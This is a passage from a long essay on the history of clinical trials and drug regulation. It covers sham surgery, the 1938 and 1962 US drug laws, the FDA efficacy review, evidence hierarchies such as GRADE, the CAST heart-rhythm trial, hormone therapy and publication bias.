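*Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile* describes many ways surgeons have since found to imitate an operation, such as inserting an instrument without switching on the part that treats the patient. A 2002 trial tested keyhole surgery for arthritis of the knee, which American surgeons were performing about 650,000 times a year at roughly $5,000 each. This time, patients knew they might get a sham operation, which was only three skin cuts. The surgery worked no better than the sham, and about 86% of sham patients believed they had had the real operation. Yet Hostiuc and colleagues note that surgeons were still performing the procedure 14 years later.

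The objection still holds for some operations. No one can ethically fake major surgery, and results also depend on the surgeon's skill. Murphy (2016) reports in an editorial, *The Evolution of Randomised Control Trials*, that randomized trials make up 3.4% of articles in leading surgical journals.

### How slow was the change?

The Oxford Database of Perinatal Trials covers studies from 57 countries on pregnancy, birth and newborn babies, beginning in 1950. Alternation and similar methods were the most common way of assigning patients in these trials until the early 1960s, and still accounted for nearly a quarter of trials in the late 1970s, 30 years after the streptomycin trial. They were probably even more common than the database shows, because some researchers described alternation as random. *Randomisation and baseline comparisons in clinical trials* (1990) later reviewed 80 reports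 of supposedly randomized trials in four leading journals and found that 30% gave no clear evidence that the researchers had randomized patients.

The number of trials also grew slowly. Across 18 general medical journals, reports of trials peaked in 1986 at 242, or about 13 per journal. More than two thirds of all the trials these journals reported had fewer than 100 participants. In recent decades, randomized trials have become more common in three of the most cited medical journals, but their share of all clinical research papers has barely changed.

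*The Impact of Randomized Clinical Trials on Health Policy and Medical Practice* (Gelband, 1983), a report for the US Congress, cites an estimate that controlled trials had shown only 10 to 20% of medical procedures to be effective. The estimate is rough, and it does not mean the others were useless. Gelband adds that researchers first used randomized trials for drugs and vaccines, and adopted them later and more slowly for devices and procedures.

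Even after trials had produced an answer, textbooks could take years to include it. Streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, can reopen the blocked artery that causes a heart attack. In 1992 Joseph Lau, Elliott Antman and colleagues combined the results of 33 streptokinase trials, adding them one at a time in the order they had appeared. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the combined results already showed a reduction in deaths that was unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, many of whom were controls who did not get the drug. Those trials made the estimate more precise but hardly changed it.

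In a companion paper the same year, Antman, Lau and colleagues compared such running totals with the advice in textbooks and review articles. Most experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs for routine use until more than a decade after the combined evidence became clear. Stubbornness explains only part of this delay. Most of the early trials were too small to convince anyone on their own, nobody had combined their results in 1973, and doctors needed a reliable way to do so.

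### What weakened the resistance

Public money and central organization helped first, especially in Britain. The MRC could recruit patients from several hospitals under a single plan, which individual doctors could not do. Chalmers (2013), in *The UK Medical Research Council and clinical trials, 1934-1960*, considers the MRC's contribution to trial methods between 1944 and 1960 exceptionally important. The MRC also moved experienced people from trials of one disease to trials of another. *As Depressing As It Was Predictable?*, a history of British lung cancer trials, describes an MRC committee that recommended a randomized trial of radiotherapy. Its members included Hill, and its chairman had also worked on the streptomycin trials.

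Hill was also an effective teacher. His 1937 textbook began as 17 articles in *The Lancet* and went through 12 editions in 54 years, according to *Woods and Russell, Hill, and the emergence of medical statistics*. He also arranged 23 papers by British speakers for an international meeting on trials. The papers appeared as a book in 1960, beginning with ethics. But the textbook's long defense of alternation may have slowed one part of the change.

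In the United States, a new profession gave some doctors a career in testing drugs. Gold had noticed that a distinguished pharmacologist followed strict rules of evidence in animal studies but seemed to abandon them when he studied the same drug in people. Gold called the work "clinical pharmacology" in the hope of holding human studies to laboratory standards. He became a professor of the subject at Cornell in the late 1940s. Johns Hopkins opened the country's first division of clinical pharmacology in 1954, and a specialist journal followed in 1960. In a search of English-language papers, 78 published up to 1960 had "double blind" in the title, compared with at least 144 in 1972 alone.

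Hill recalled that when few drugs worked, researchers only had to ask whether a new one did anything. By 1965 doctors had many powerful drugs and wanted to know which worked best, at what dose and for whom. Such differences were often too small for a doctor to notice in ordinary practice.

Trials also showed that some accepted treatments did not work, such as the angina operation and, later, the heart-rhythm drugs that turned out to cause deaths. Even an inconclusive trial could be useful. Hill argued that without the trials of anticlotting drugs for heart disease, doctors would have felt almost compelled to go on prescribing them, perhaps for life, without knowing how weak the case for them was. These influences overlapped in time, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

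Drug companies both helped and hindered the adoption of trials. Podolsky describes how Upjohn's research department made a passionate plea for double-blind testing in the 1950s. When Gold found that a Searle drug had failed, a Searle employee told him that "one has to accept these trials." But a firm that sold khellin, an angina drug, left Gold's unfavorable study out of its brochure, and Gold wrote on his copy that it mentioned "only positive papers."

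In 1957 Gold and his colleagues imagined that doctors with a mild interest in research could test drugs in their own practices and clear the useless ones off the shelves. But rigorous trials needed teams and money that few practices had, and drug companies eventually became their main funders. The companies could choose which drugs to test, even when they followed every rule for a fair trial.

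## How did the law come to require drug trials?

Drug companies became the main funders of trials largely because American law began to require trials. Since 1962 a company has had to show in controlled studies that a new drug works before selling it. The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, required no testing. As late as 1934, state courts tended to treat experiments on patients as malpractice.

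### From labels to safety tests

The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act mainly regulated labels. Manufacturers had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, and many stopped using them rather than name them. But in 1911, in a case about Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false statements covered only a drug's ingredients and identity, so a company could still lie about what the drug cured. Congress responded in 1912 by banning false claims "intended to defraud," which meant the government had to prove that the seller knew the product was worthless.

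*FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* (Junod, 2008) shows how hard it was to prove that a seller intended to defraud customers. Banbar was a diabetes remedy made of milk sugar and horsetail, a plant. Insulin was already available, but some diabetics gave it up for Banbar. When the FDA seized the product in the mid-1930s, the seller presented thank-you letters from customers. Officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

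Senate hearings on a stronger drug law began in December 1933, but the bill stalled for years. In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections. The company had dissolved the drug in a poison related to antifreeze and had not tested the mixture on animals or people. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

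The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to submit safety tests to the FDA before selling a new drug. If the agency did not respond within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could start selling the drug. Officials used the safety rule to block some worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes, since a patient who relied on one could die. But they usually had no power to demand evidence that a drug worked. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) describes how the FDA told one company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but still allowed the drug onto the market.

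### Proof that a drug works

The American Medical Association had tried to evaluate drugs itself. From 1905 its drug council charged manufacturers a fee to review their products, and the association's journal accepted advertisements only for drugs with the council's seal. The council wanted clinical studies but had neither the money to run them nor the authority to demand them. In the 1950s the association dropped the seal, and its advertising revenue rose sharply.

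In 1957 Maxwell Finland, an infectious disease specialist at Harvard, called for controlled studies of new antibiotics, which he said companies were promoting with testimonials. He particularly disliked products that combined several drugs in fixed proportions. According to Hektoen International (2020), he told government agencies that these products encouraged "shotgun therapy" and the spread of resistant bacteria. Podolsky credits him with helping to start the process that led to the 1962 law.

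In the late 1950s, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on drug prices and drug companies' profits. The companies defended themselves by pointing to the cost of research. The FDA's chief lawyer, William Goodrich, later said that they had "stepped right into the bear trap," because their defense drew attention to what the research consisted of. By his account, a company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, and one would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and all had done fine. The clinical pharmacologist Louis Lasagna testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find." A former medical director of the drug company Squibb acknowledged that most research fails, but complained that companies "market so many of their failures."

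Kefauver's bill lacked support until the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. The FDA never approved it, because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, had doubts. But the company seeking approval had sent samples to thousands of American doctors, who gave them to patients without saying that the drug was experimental. According to Junod, more than a dozen American babies were affected. In October 1962 Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments.

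The new law ended approval by default, so a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, and it made researchers get patients' informed consent. It also required "substantial evidence" that a drug would do what its label claimed. That is a fairly low standard in American law, but the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, a phrase added during last-minute bargaining. A government lawyer saw at once that the wording "gives us all kinds of power," though the industry did not fully appreciate what it had agreed to.

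### What counts as well-controlled?

Congress did not define the phrase, and it took the FDA until 1970 to write a definition that held up in court. A backlog of old drugs forced the agency to act. The 1962 law required it to find out whether the drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938 also worked. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose 30 expert panels reviewed about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 uses among them. The panels relied on company data, published studies and their own experience. Five of them examined combinations like those Finland had criticized, according to *FDA and Panalba* (Mintz, 1969). When the FDA tried to take one such combination, Upjohn's Panalba, off the market, the courts initially stopped it.

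The agency now faced a possible formal hearing for every drug it wanted to remove. In *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, the U.S. Supreme Court later estimated that there could be 1,000 to 3,500 hearings, each probably lasting weeks. In September 1969 the FDA published rules that defined a well-controlled study and denied a hearing to any company that could not offer one. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware struck down the rules because the agency had not asked for comments first. The FDA issued them again in May 1970, and this time they were upheld.

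Under the rules, a study had to compare the drug with a placebo, no treatment, another drug or the records of past patients. Podolsky writes that the double-blind, placebo-controlled trial was the ideal unless there was a clear reason against it. Uncontrolled studies did not count as evidence of effectiveness, and a company needed positive results from at least two acceptable studies. By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and granted none.

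Few studies from before 1962 could meet this standard. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, recalled that studies often had no written plan and almost never had one for the statistics. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces figures that the FDA gave Congress. By 1984, about 2,225 of the 3,400 products had been found effective for at least one use, which left roughly a third with no proven use. Junod reports that the review removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations from the market. Some of them may have worked, but their makers may not have thought an old drug worth the cost of a new trial.

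The review has also been slow. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on a group of hormone pills dated May 27, 2026, 60 years after the review began, and five cases are still open. A drug can stay on sale while its case is open, so delay benefits a company that expects to lose.

### The three phases

Rules issued in 1963 set out the three phases of testing that companies still follow. Before giving a new drug to people, a company must send the FDA its results from animal tests, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people. Phase 2, the first controlled test of whether the drug works, usually has no more than a few hundred patients and often uses a surrogate endpoint such as blood pressure. Phase 3 involves a more varied group of several hundred to several thousand patients.

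Each phase helps researchers design the next one, and a harmful drug can fail before thousands of people have taken it. The number of people in a phase also determines which side effects researchers are likely to see. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing a case is only 5% among 50 people, 26% among 300, and 95% among 3,000. For a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000, the chance among 3,000 people is only 26%. This is one reason the FDA often asks for more studies, sometimes called Phase 4, after approval.

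### How a veto changes what companies test

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that the FDA's model would transfer easily to AI, but they explain how it affects drug companies. They define approval regulation as required testing plus a regulator's veto, which can apply to stages of a product's development as well as to its sale. A law that only required companies to publish their tests would lack the veto. The FDA's standard of proof is probably higher than a company's own, so companies test more than they otherwise would and follow the agency's methods more closely.

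In an invented example, a company has a drug with a 30% chance of working and would earn $500 million from selling it. The company can run a weak study, which nearly always gives a favorable result, or a randomized trial, which is expensive and usually reveals when a drug is useless. It sells the drug only if the result is favorable.

| | Weak study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 million | $50 million |
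| Chance of a favorable result if the drug works | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of a favorable result if it doesn't | 90% | 5% |
| Overall chance of a favorable result | 90% | 27.5% |
| Expected profit if doctors accept either study | $449 million | $87.5 million |
| Expected profit if a regulator accepts only the trial | a loss of $1 million | $87.5 million |

The company will choose the weak study if doctors accept either one, but it will run the trial if a regulator accepts nothing else. Requiring the trial raises the share of such drugs on the market that work from 30% to 87%.

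The veto also affects which drugs a company tests. If the drug had only a 5% chance of working, the company would drop it, as the regulator wants, because the trial would cost more than the company could expect to earn. But the company would also drop the original drug, with its 30% chance, if the disease were so rare that sales would bring in only $150 million. Companies did drop drugs for this reason. According to *Orphans in the Market*, people began to speak of "orphaned" drugs as American regulation changed after 1962, and Congress later passed a law to encourage companies to develop drugs for rare diseases.

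Carpenter and Ezell add that companies have a continuing reason to cooperate. Companies earn more from new drugs than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable company wants a good reputation with the agency that will judge its next product.

### Did scandals make the law?

The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, presents the FDA's history as a series of public scandals. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly hold that new regulatory laws generally follow disasters. The dates seem to support this view, since the sulfanilamide deaths came a year before the 1938 law and news of thalidomide came just before the 1962 law.

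The bill that became the 1938 law was already four years old when the poisonings happened. The deaths got it through Congress. According to *Part II* of the FDA's official history, the outcry also reshaped the bill's drug provisions. Junod notes that the requirement for safety data before sale was added with little discussion.

In 1962 the disaster and the remedy were less closely connected. Thalidomide was unsafe, but a rule that drugs must work would not have kept it off the market if it worked as a sedative. The demand for proof of effectiveness came from people like Finland and from Kefauver's hearings. Thalidomide ended the opposition. Kelsey recalled that years of fighting over the law "suddenly melted away." The disaster also shifted the bill's emphasis from prices to safety and effectiveness, and most of Kefauver's measures to increase price competition disappeared.

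Congress could require controlled studies in 1962 because researchers had spent decades working out how to do them. In 1938 Congress had asked only for "all methods reasonably applicable." FDA scientists published a guide to trial design in 1944, but with a disclaimer that it was "not a regulation." By 1962 the streptomycin trial and Gold's double-blind studies had shown how to run a good trial, and a new profession of clinical pharmacologists could explain the methods to senators. One of these pharmacologists, William Beaver, is credited with drafting the FDA's definition of a well-controlled study.

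The scandal theory also leaves out scandals that did not lead to laws. Officials could show a court that Banbar's customers had died, but most of the public had never heard of the product, and the law did not change. No disaster prompted the rules of 1969 and 1970, which finally specified what kind of study companies needed. The agency wrote them to avoid thousands of hearings. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, warns that attention to one notorious drug can hide institutional problems that predate the drug and continue after the reform.

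### The cost of waiting

The best-known criticism of the 1962 law is that it kept useful drugs from patients. The number of innovative new drugs approved in the United States fell from an average of 50 a year in 1955–60 to 17 a year in 1965–70, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law for much of the decline. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he found that the law and its enforcement had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, without reducing the proportion that were ineffective. He put the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

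Peltzman compares the years before and after 1962, so his argument has the same weakness as a trial that compares new patients with past ones, because other things changed too. Thalidomide alone might have made companies and doctors more cautious, even without a new law. The efficacy review also suggests that losing many of the missing drugs did no harm, since about a third of the older products had no proven use.

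The case for having a regulator depends largely on whether doctors can recognize useless drugs on their own. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a 2016 reply to Peltzman, argues that they can't, because only good trials reveal what a drug does. Without a regulator, companies that run cheap, poor trials will outcompete those that run good ones. The history of bloodletting and the angina operation supports the claim about doctors, who kept believing in both after long experience with them. But the reply also accepts that a regulator can set its standards too high.

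Delay can do harm. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call the law a bigger tragedy than thalidomide because of the drugs that companies never developed. They also say the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the original disaster, but this overlooks its controls on experimental drugs like the samples given to American patients. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits." Those vaccines had still gone through large randomized trials, so the benefit came from faster testing and review rather than from skipping trials.

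### Faster approval and unfinished studies

The FDA has been under pressure to move faster since the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, when dying patients demanded drugs that were still in trials. In 1987 it created a way for some patients to get experimental drugs outside the usual blinded studies. In 1992 it adopted rules for accelerated approval, which let it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, usually on condition that the company keep studying whether patients benefit. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that more than one in ten new drugs since then have used this route.

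In 1992, Congress also passed a law requiring drug companies to pay fees that help fund the FDA. The money was meant to speed up reviews, but it made the agency partly dependent on the companies it regulates. A company owes the fee for an application whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so the fee does not directly reward approval. But Congress must regularly renew the fee program, and the industry takes part in the negotiations, which gives the agency a reason to keep companies satisfied with its speed.

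Carpenter said on Microsoft's podcast that he was open to faster approvals and surrogate endpoints, provided that some follow-up came afterwards. That follow-up is often late. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies within five years. Some of the others may have needed longer, but companies also have less reason to hurry once a drug is on sale. The FDA can withdraw an approval, and a company may worry about its reputation with the agency. But an unfinished study loses the company very little because it no longer delays sales, and finishing it might show that the drug doesn't work.

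## How did medicine learn to rank evidence?

The FDA's 1970 rules set out for drug companies which studies counted, but doctors had no equivalent when they chose a treatment. A doctor might know of a small trial that favored a drug, a larger survey of patients that didn't, and a senior colleague who was convinced it worked. From the 1970s, researchers developed evidence hierarchies to help with such conflicts.

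### Opinion, observation and trials

On March 20, 1972, the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane gave a lecture in Edinburgh on the effectiveness and efficiency of Britain's National Health Service. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Random reflections on the Cochrane half centenary* (2022), he had offered to withdraw seven months earlier because he had made little progress on the accompanying book. The book became one of the most cited works in the movement that followed.

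Blunt, in *Random Reflections*, quotes Cochrane's argument. Cochrane gave doctors' opinions little weight because they involved no measurement and no attempt to find out what would have happened without treatment. He thought studies that compared groups of patients were better, but he called some of the comparison groups, such as people who had refused the treatment, "positively grotesque." He preferred randomized trials because their groups were comparable.

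Cochrane also described the "snags" of trials, including small samples and too much faith in tests of statistical significance. He denied that trials were the only useful method. Even so, Blunt doubts that Cochrane was proposing a ranking. Cochrane called observational evidence "thoroughly unsatisfactory," which seems to leave only trials to rank.

The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination turned the idea into a formal scale for ranking evidence. In 1976 the provinces' deputy health ministers asked it to work out what doctors should do at routine check-ups. It spent two years on its method before it reviewed the evidence on 78 conditions. Its 1979 report advised doctors to replace the annual check-up with checks suited to the patient's age.

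*Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (Atkins, Eccles and colleagues, 2004) describes the scale. Randomized trials were good evidence (level I), cohort and case-control studies were fair evidence (level II), and expert opinion was poor evidence (level III). Cohort studies follow people who did and didn't have a treatment, while case-control studies compare people who have a disease with people who don't. The level of evidence directly determined the strength of a recommendation.

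The scale was easy to use but too simple, since it ranked a small, badly run trial above a large, careful observational study. The task force later addressed this. In *Methodology*, a chapter of its handbook, Dingle warns that a poor trial may be less persuasive than a good study without random assignment.

### Combining trials

A scale of this kind doesn't help a doctor who has ten trials of the same treatment, most of them too small to give a clear answer. In 1979 Cochrane criticized the medical profession for failing to keep an up-to-date summary of all randomized trials. *From meta‐analysis to Cochrane reviews* describes how a group in Oxford took up the idea, starting with pregnancy and childbirth. The first Cochrane Centre opened there in 1992, and an international network grew from it.

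The method has two parts. In a systematic review, researchers search for every relevant trial and state in advance which ones they will include. In a pooled analysis, or meta-analysis, they calculate the difference between treated patients and controls within each trial, then average those differences, giving more weight to more precise trials.

Suppose four trials each compare 200 patients on a drug with 200 on a placebo, and in each trial 20 treated patients and 30 controls die. The drug seems to prevent five deaths per 100 patients. But the margin of error in each trial is about 6.5 deaths per 100, so a reader who just counted the trials that showed a clear effect would find none. Pooling the four trials halves the margin to about 3.2, which is small enough to rule out the possibility that the drug does nothing.

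Review articles had rarely followed this approach. In 1987 Cynthia Mulrow found that reviews in the major general medical journals had usually ignored basic scientific principles, according to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*. Pooling can't remove a bias that the trials share or include trials that nobody published. Atkins and colleagues therefore opposed giving systematic reviews their own place at the top of a hierarchy, since a well-conducted review may find only bad studies.

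### The heart-rhythm drugs

Hierarchies also gave a low rank to reasoning from how the body works. The best-known argument for this comes from two drugs, encainide and flecainide. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008) point out in *GRADE* that the FDA licensed both drugs because of their effect on heart rhythm, a surrogate endpoint.

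The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in June 1987 to find out whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats saved lives. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Patients first tried one or more of three drugs openly, to see whether any suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, this had worked for 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). The researchers randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo, which should have favored the drugs.

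Instead, patients on encainide and flecainide died more often, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial in April 1989. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on a placebo (3.0%), after an average of ten months. The final count, in Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 of 755 and 26 of 743, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, but that part also ended early because of excess deaths, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

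Doctors would have struggled to notice the harm among their own patients. Fainting and other nonfatal problems were equally common in both groups. A doctor would have seen the extra beats disappear, and if the patient later died, heart disease would have been an obvious explanation.

Philosophers often use this case to argue that statistical evidence is better than evidence about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes an objection by Holman, who sees the case as an example of massive bias from drug company funding and thinks it can't support so general a conclusion. But even if company money helped spread the mistake, a trial that counted deaths was still needed to expose it.

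### When can a surrogate replace the real outcome?

CAST showed that a drug can improve a surrogate that predicts the outcome and still make the outcome worse. The extra beats may have been a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, or the drugs may have done harm in some other way.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test, under which the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If blood pressure passes this test as a surrogate for stroke, patients who end up with the same blood pressure should have the same risk of stroke whether or not they took the drug. If those on the drug have more strokes than their blood pressure predicts, the drug is also affecting them in a way that blood pressure doesn't measure.

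One trial can rarely show that a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on the real outcome, so researchers also compare many trials. Treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the outcome more, by an amount that can be predicted from the surrogate. These trials must measure the real outcome too, so researchers can't validate a surrogate without first doing the slow studies it is supposed to replace. Even then, the result may not hold for a drug that works differently. The same demands apply to other stand-ins, such as AI benchmark scores.

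Surrogates can also turn out to be right. In the early 1990s Dingle used eye pressure as an example of an unproven surrogate, because studies had shown that drugs lowered it but not that they slowed glaucoma. Later randomized trials showed that lowering eye pressure slows the disease. For accelerated approval, the FDA asks only that a surrogate be reasonably likely to predict a benefit, so the follow-up studies are an essential part of the evidence.

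### Evidence-based medicine

In 1992 a group centered on McMaster University in Canada proposed that every doctor should learn to judge evidence. *Evidence-Based Medicine* (Guyatt, Cairns and colleagues, 1992) describes a junior doctor treating a man of 43 who has just had his first seizure and fears another. In "the way of the past," her seniors tell her the risk is high, and she tells him so. In "the way of the future," she spends half an hour and $2.68 searching a database and finds a sound study. She can then tell him that his risk is 43 to 51% in the first year but probably below 20% once he has gone 18 months without a seizure.

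The group still valued experience, especially in diagnosis, and considered knowledge of how diseases work necessary but insufficient. It also admitted it had no proof that patients did better when their doctors were trained this way. Until there was more evidence, it suggested limiting the approach to doctors who found the reasoning compelling, or who doubted the benefit but expected no harm and found the work "more exciting and fun." Others did not wait for that evidence, and by 1997 more than 1,000 articles had used the phrase "evidence-based medicine."

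Worrall (2007) writes that many people at first thought the message was that only randomized trials carried real scientific weight. The 1992 paper had warned teachers against this interpretation. Its opening example didn't involve a trial, because the doctor wanted to know how the disease would develop, not whether a treatment worked.

### Hormone therapy

Many doctors in the 1990s prescribed hormones to women after menopause, partly to prevent heart disease. In observational studies, women who took hormones had fewer heart attacks. In the Nurses' Health Study, a large American cohort, their risk was about 40% lower. But women who chose hormones tended to be wealthier and healthier to begin with.

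The Women's Health Initiative, a trial funded by the US government, randomly assigned 16,608 women to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Researchers stopped it in 2002, after following the women for an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were seven more heart attacks and other coronary events, eight more strokes and eight more breast cancers, but five fewer hip fractures.

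The lack of random assignment only partly explained the disagreement. Women in the trial were 63 on average, while many in the cohort had started hormones near menopause. The cohort's usual analysis also compared women already taking hormones with women who weren't, so it could miss those who had a heart attack soon after starting and then stopped. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the cohort as if it were a trial, following women from the time they started, and most of the disagreement disappeared. The observational data were better than the first analyses had suggested, but researchers looked for the problem only because of the trial.

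### How GRADE rates evidence

By 2000, many scales for ranking evidence were in competition. Twelve assessors examined six leading ones for Atkins and colleagues. Most had helped to develop a scale, but they agreed little about which ones were sensible. The group behind the exercise created a new system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). By 2008, more than 25 organizations used it, including the World Health Organization.

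GRADE gives all the evidence on a question a single rating of high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Raters lower the rating if the studies are flawed, contradict one another, address the question only indirectly, are too small to be precise, or seem to be missing unfavorable results. They can raise it for observational evidence if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

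Guyatt and colleagues conclude that the early evidence that hormones prevented heart disease was of very low quality. The table works through the rating.

| Question for the rater | Answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of studies are they? | Observational | Low |
| Do the results agree? | No | Very low |
| Is the effect very large? | No, about 40% lower risk at best | Very low |
| Would the likely biases hide a benefit? | No, healthier women took hormones, which exaggerates it | Very low |

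Evidence for the heart-rhythm drugs would have rated low, because suppressing extra beats is only indirectly related to preventing death.

GRADE also separates the quality of evidence from the strength of a recommendation, which the Canadian scale had tied together. Good trials show that long-term warfarin prevents further blood clots in people who have had one, but it also causes bleeding, and patients differ in how they weigh the two, so under GRADE it gets only a weak recommendation. The evidence linking aspirin to a dangerous illness in children with chickenpox is weak, but another painkiller works about as well, so the recommendation to use it instead can be strong.

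Rating evidence with GRADE still takes judgment, and the instructions became hard to follow. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) introduces a shorter version because 20 years of papers had left the guidance poorly organized and partly out of date. Under *Core GRADE 4* (2025), trials still start with a high rating and other studies with a low one.

### Can observation be enough?

Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without randomly assigning anyone to smoke. In another 1965 lecture, on how to tell cause from coincidence, Hill noted that smokers died of lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers. The risk rose with the number of cigarettes, and different kinds of studies agreed. He offered such points as aids to judgment and refused to turn them into strict rules.

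Fisher had suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smoking did not cause cancer and smokers had nine times the risk, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If half of smokers had it, at most one non-smoker in 18 could, and nobody knew of any such gene.

The same calculation shows why the hormone evidence was so much weaker. If users had a 40% lower risk, non-users had about 1.7 times their risk, so a hidden cause might need to be only 1.7 times as common among non-users to explain the gap. Ordinary differences in wealth and health could plausibly account for much of it.

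The smoking evidence would have rated only fair on the 1979 scale, which is a strong objection to that scale. The objection is weaker against GRADE, because raters can give credit for a huge effect that grows with the dose. But few treatments have effects that large, and for the rest random assignment is still the best protection against hidden differences between the groups being compared.

### Do trial results carry over?

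A trial's results can be correct for its own patients but may not hold for others. The 1992 paper conceded that most patients to whom doctors want to apply a trial's results would not have qualified for the trial. In 2005 the neurologist Peter Rothwell argued that researchers and regulators neglected this problem. One of his examples was a trial of surgery to prevent strokes by clearing a neck artery. The trial accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records and initially rejected 40% of applicants. Other surgeons later reported much higher death rates from the operation, so its benefit in ordinary hospitals was less certain.

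In 2018 the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued more generally that random assignment helps researchers estimate an average effect for the people in a trial, but that this average may depend on conditions that differ elsewhere. Suppose a drug prevents ten deaths per 100 patients with one form of a disease and none in patients with another. It would prevent eight deaths per 100 patients in a trial where 80% have the first form, but only two per 100 in a hospital where 20% do. Doctors can't tell which result to expect unless they know why the drug works, and hierarchies ranked that kind of knowledge low.

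A defender of trials can reply that doctors should use such knowledge to decide where a trial's result applies, not to replace the trial. GRADE partly allows for this by letting raters mark evidence down when the patients studied differ from those the advice is for, but it has no formula for how much difference matters.

Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that doctors applied the result of CAST too broadly by avoiding flecainide in almost everyone with a damaged or abnormal heart. Nearly four fifths of CAST patients had entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack, and over a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. In a later study of patients with stable coronary disease and another rhythm disorder, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of similar patients on other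 rhythm drugs.

However, doctors had chosen who got flecainide in that study, much as women had chosen whether to take hormones. Another study found worse results with drugs in flecainide's class in patients with obstructed coronary arteries. Karakasis and colleagues therefore want doctors to wait for new studies that follow patients from the start of treatment before changing their practice.

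## How did medicine deal with unpublished and badly reported trials?

Even a careful review of the evidence can reach the wrong answer if researchers publish only their favorable trials. Since the 1990s medicine has tried to prevent this with a checklist for reporting trials, public registries and eventually a law.

### The file drawer

Suppose researchers run 20 trials of a useless drug, and each trial has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that it works. On average, one trial will look positive. If journals publish only that one, doctors will see the favorable trial but not the other 19. This is publication bias, which Robert Rosenthal called the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals are full of the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers.

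To measure the bias, researchers need a list of trials that includes the unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list, because a company seeking approval for a drug must report all its Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials.

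| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

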